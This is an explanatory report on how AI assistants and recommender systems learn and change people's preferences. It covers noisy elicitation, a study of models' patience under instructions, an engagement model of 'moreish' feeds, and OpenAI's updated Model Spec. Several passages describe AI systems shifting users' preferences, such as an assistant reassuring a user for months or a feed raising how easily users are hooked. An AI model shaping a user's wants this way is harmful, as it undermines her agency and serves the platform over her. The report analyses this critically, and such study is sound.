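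Legitimate changes, in the paper's sense, include those that come from thinking more about the question or adopting a new value, while noise includes changes due to tiredness or wandering attention. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could be either kind of change. Suppose a woman starts by weighing all eight features and ends up looking only at how many years of life each patient would gain. A system should learn from her last session if she has worked out what matters to her, but from her first if she is tired of the survey.

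The paper concludes that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. Developers could also show a participant two conflicting answers and ask her about them. Conflicting answers to repeated pairs within a session also give a rough idea of how much noise there is, since people are unlikely to change their values and change them back in a single sitting.

The reasons people give for changing their minds don't settle every case, however. Alice may explain sensibly that she used to worry too much about food, but whether her change of mind is legitimate depends partly on what caused it. Her assistant spent months reassuring her, and she may not know how much that affected her.

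### Patient and impatient advice

An assistant deciding which of a user's preferences to follow often has to choose between what she wants now and what she will want later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how patient 12 language models were and whether instructions could change this. The models chose between rewards such as 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. The researchers used these choices to estimate a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed.

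Each model received instructions to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. The discount factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two conditions, from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that difference. Some of the other models, including GPT-4o, made less patient choices under the future-oriented instructions.

DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. When told to act as an AI system, they tended to wait for the larger reward. All 12 models are now well behind the best models, so the results are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

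If a short instruction can make an assistant more or less patient, a company could give it that instruction without the user seeing it. A pension provider might want a patient assistant, and a lender an impatient one. When people have present bias, an assistant that is patient by default also favors their earlier plans over their later impulses. It will agree with the woman who signed up for the long exercise class and disagree with her the next morning, when she would rather stay in bed.

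The experiment is only indirect evidence about how models give advice. The models played a role, made choices over a few cents and replied with a single number; they did not advise a user who had described her plans. Following an instruction to be patient is also different from recognising how patient a particular user is. Mazyaki and colleagues found that none of the models changed its choices when the instructions placed it in Iran, Europe or the United States. They regard this as a failure of personalisation, but an assistant that guessed a user's patience from her country might be stereotyping her.

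### Why engagement can mislead

Recommender systems mostly learn what users want from what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or she may hope someone will take the bowl away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could safely refill it.

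In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Each item in her feed is worth v to her thoughtful side on average, and she gives up W by not spending the time elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks her impulsive side, which makes her go on to the next one whether or not she wants to. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the feed. If she visits at all, the expected number of items she views, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are:

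T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. These later items take up her time without benefiting her.

A platform can lengthen a user's visits by making the feed interesting for longer or by making it harder to stop scrolling.

| | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
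|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting feed | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish feed | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to nine, so a platform that measures only visit length will rate them equally good, even though one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it.

If the platform keeps raising p, making the feed harder to leave, her visits grow to ten items at p = 5/6, where her net benefit is zero. If p rises further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the feed that keeps people longest always leaves them with no net benefit. A platform that only wants to make its users happy can still produce this result by misreading their behaviour.

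A feed that is hard to stop watching can still be good for users, since funnier videos may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. If v rises along with p, users may benefit at first and lose out only later. A platform can't find the point where this changes from return visits alone, because in the model the user comes back whether her net benefit is 9 or 1. It needs other information, such as users' own reports.

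The model counts only the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgement, like the standard of the long-run self. It also keeps tastes fixed, so it explains how a platform can misread an inconsistent user but not how the platform might change her. If a month of short videos made her easier to hook, p would rise without any change to the feed. A system that planned far enough ahead could then have an influence incentive to raise p.

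Experiments suggest that people can benefit less from a platform than their heavy use of it implies. *Constructive Alignment* describes a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook reported higher well-being, read less news and became less politically polarised. The model would not predict the higher well-being. Its user foresees how long she will stay and visits only if she will benefit, so giving up the platform could never make her better off. People who feel better without Facebook may have underestimated how long they would stay, or they may have joined because their friends were there. Their reports of well-being may also leave out some of what they used it for.

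### Three proposals

*Recognising the importance of preference change* recommends that AI systems that may change people's preferences take account of how people want those preferences to form. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going with a friend, but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages. The paper calls preferences about this process "preference-change preferences" and distinguishes them from second-order preferences, which concern the preferences a person ends up with.

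This could help Alice's assistant. She has given it conflicting instructions about food, but she may have wanted all along for nobody to talk her out of her worries. The assistant could respect that wish without deciding which of those instructions should count.

An assistant that can change Alice's taste in food can also change her views about influence. After months of reassurance, she might say that she likes being reassured. The paper also accepts that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so someone would still have to weigh the two. Many people won't have a view about influence until someone asks, and the wording of the question may affect their answer.

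Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function from people's choices suits only narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale. Planning a delivery route by time and fuel might be such a task. They would have AI systems with broader uses follow standards that suit their roles, so a tutor would be allowed to try to develop a pupil's tastes but a shopping assistant would not.

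This helps explain why many people would let an AI system nudge Diana to exercise but would not let one show Bob conspiracy theories. The formal model could not explain that difference. Diana's system is a personal trainer, and motivating people is part of a trainer's job. Recommending videos provides no similar reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Doctors and lawyers have professional bodies and a long history of difficult cases to guide them. Nobody has yet worked out in the same detail what a good general-purpose assistant does, let alone a good AI companion. One assistant may also fill several roles for the same person, such as teaching her French and helping her shop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on the standards, but those affected include companies that earn more when people spend longer using their products.

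*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to keep that influence within its five limits. It would demand more of systems that have more influence, so a companion that someone talks to every day for years would need much more supervision than a website she visits once. The paper also distinguishes passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and her broad values. These distinctions let it describe conflicts that a single ranking would hide, such as when a parent works long hours to support a family and hardly sees them.

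To stay within the limits, a system would have to estimate what the user wants now and what she would have wanted under some other policy. HorizonBench results suggest that models are not yet good enough at the first estimate, which is the easier of the two. Without it, a system can't measure how much it has changed her preferences.

Developers could measure the average influence of an assistant or feed by randomly giving some users a different version and comparing how the two groups' preferences develop. This would show whether a feed makes people more impatient on average, for example, but not whether it had made any particular person more impatient.

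### OpenAI's stated policy

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

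Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Model Spec covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. HorizonBench tests much the same skill. According to the article, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

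These values count against the way Alice's assistant changed her. Soothing her until she stopped worrying did not help her understand her health or choose for herself. The values are less useful for deciding how to handle the order she has just placed. Letting her choose could mean accepting the order or keeping the commitment she asked for, since binding oneself in advance is also a way of acting for oneself. Her health problems are a reason for care, but she knows about them and wants the burger anyway.

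Good examples could show a model what to do in such cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds most of the small edits to be improvements. But he objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help a model with difficult cases.
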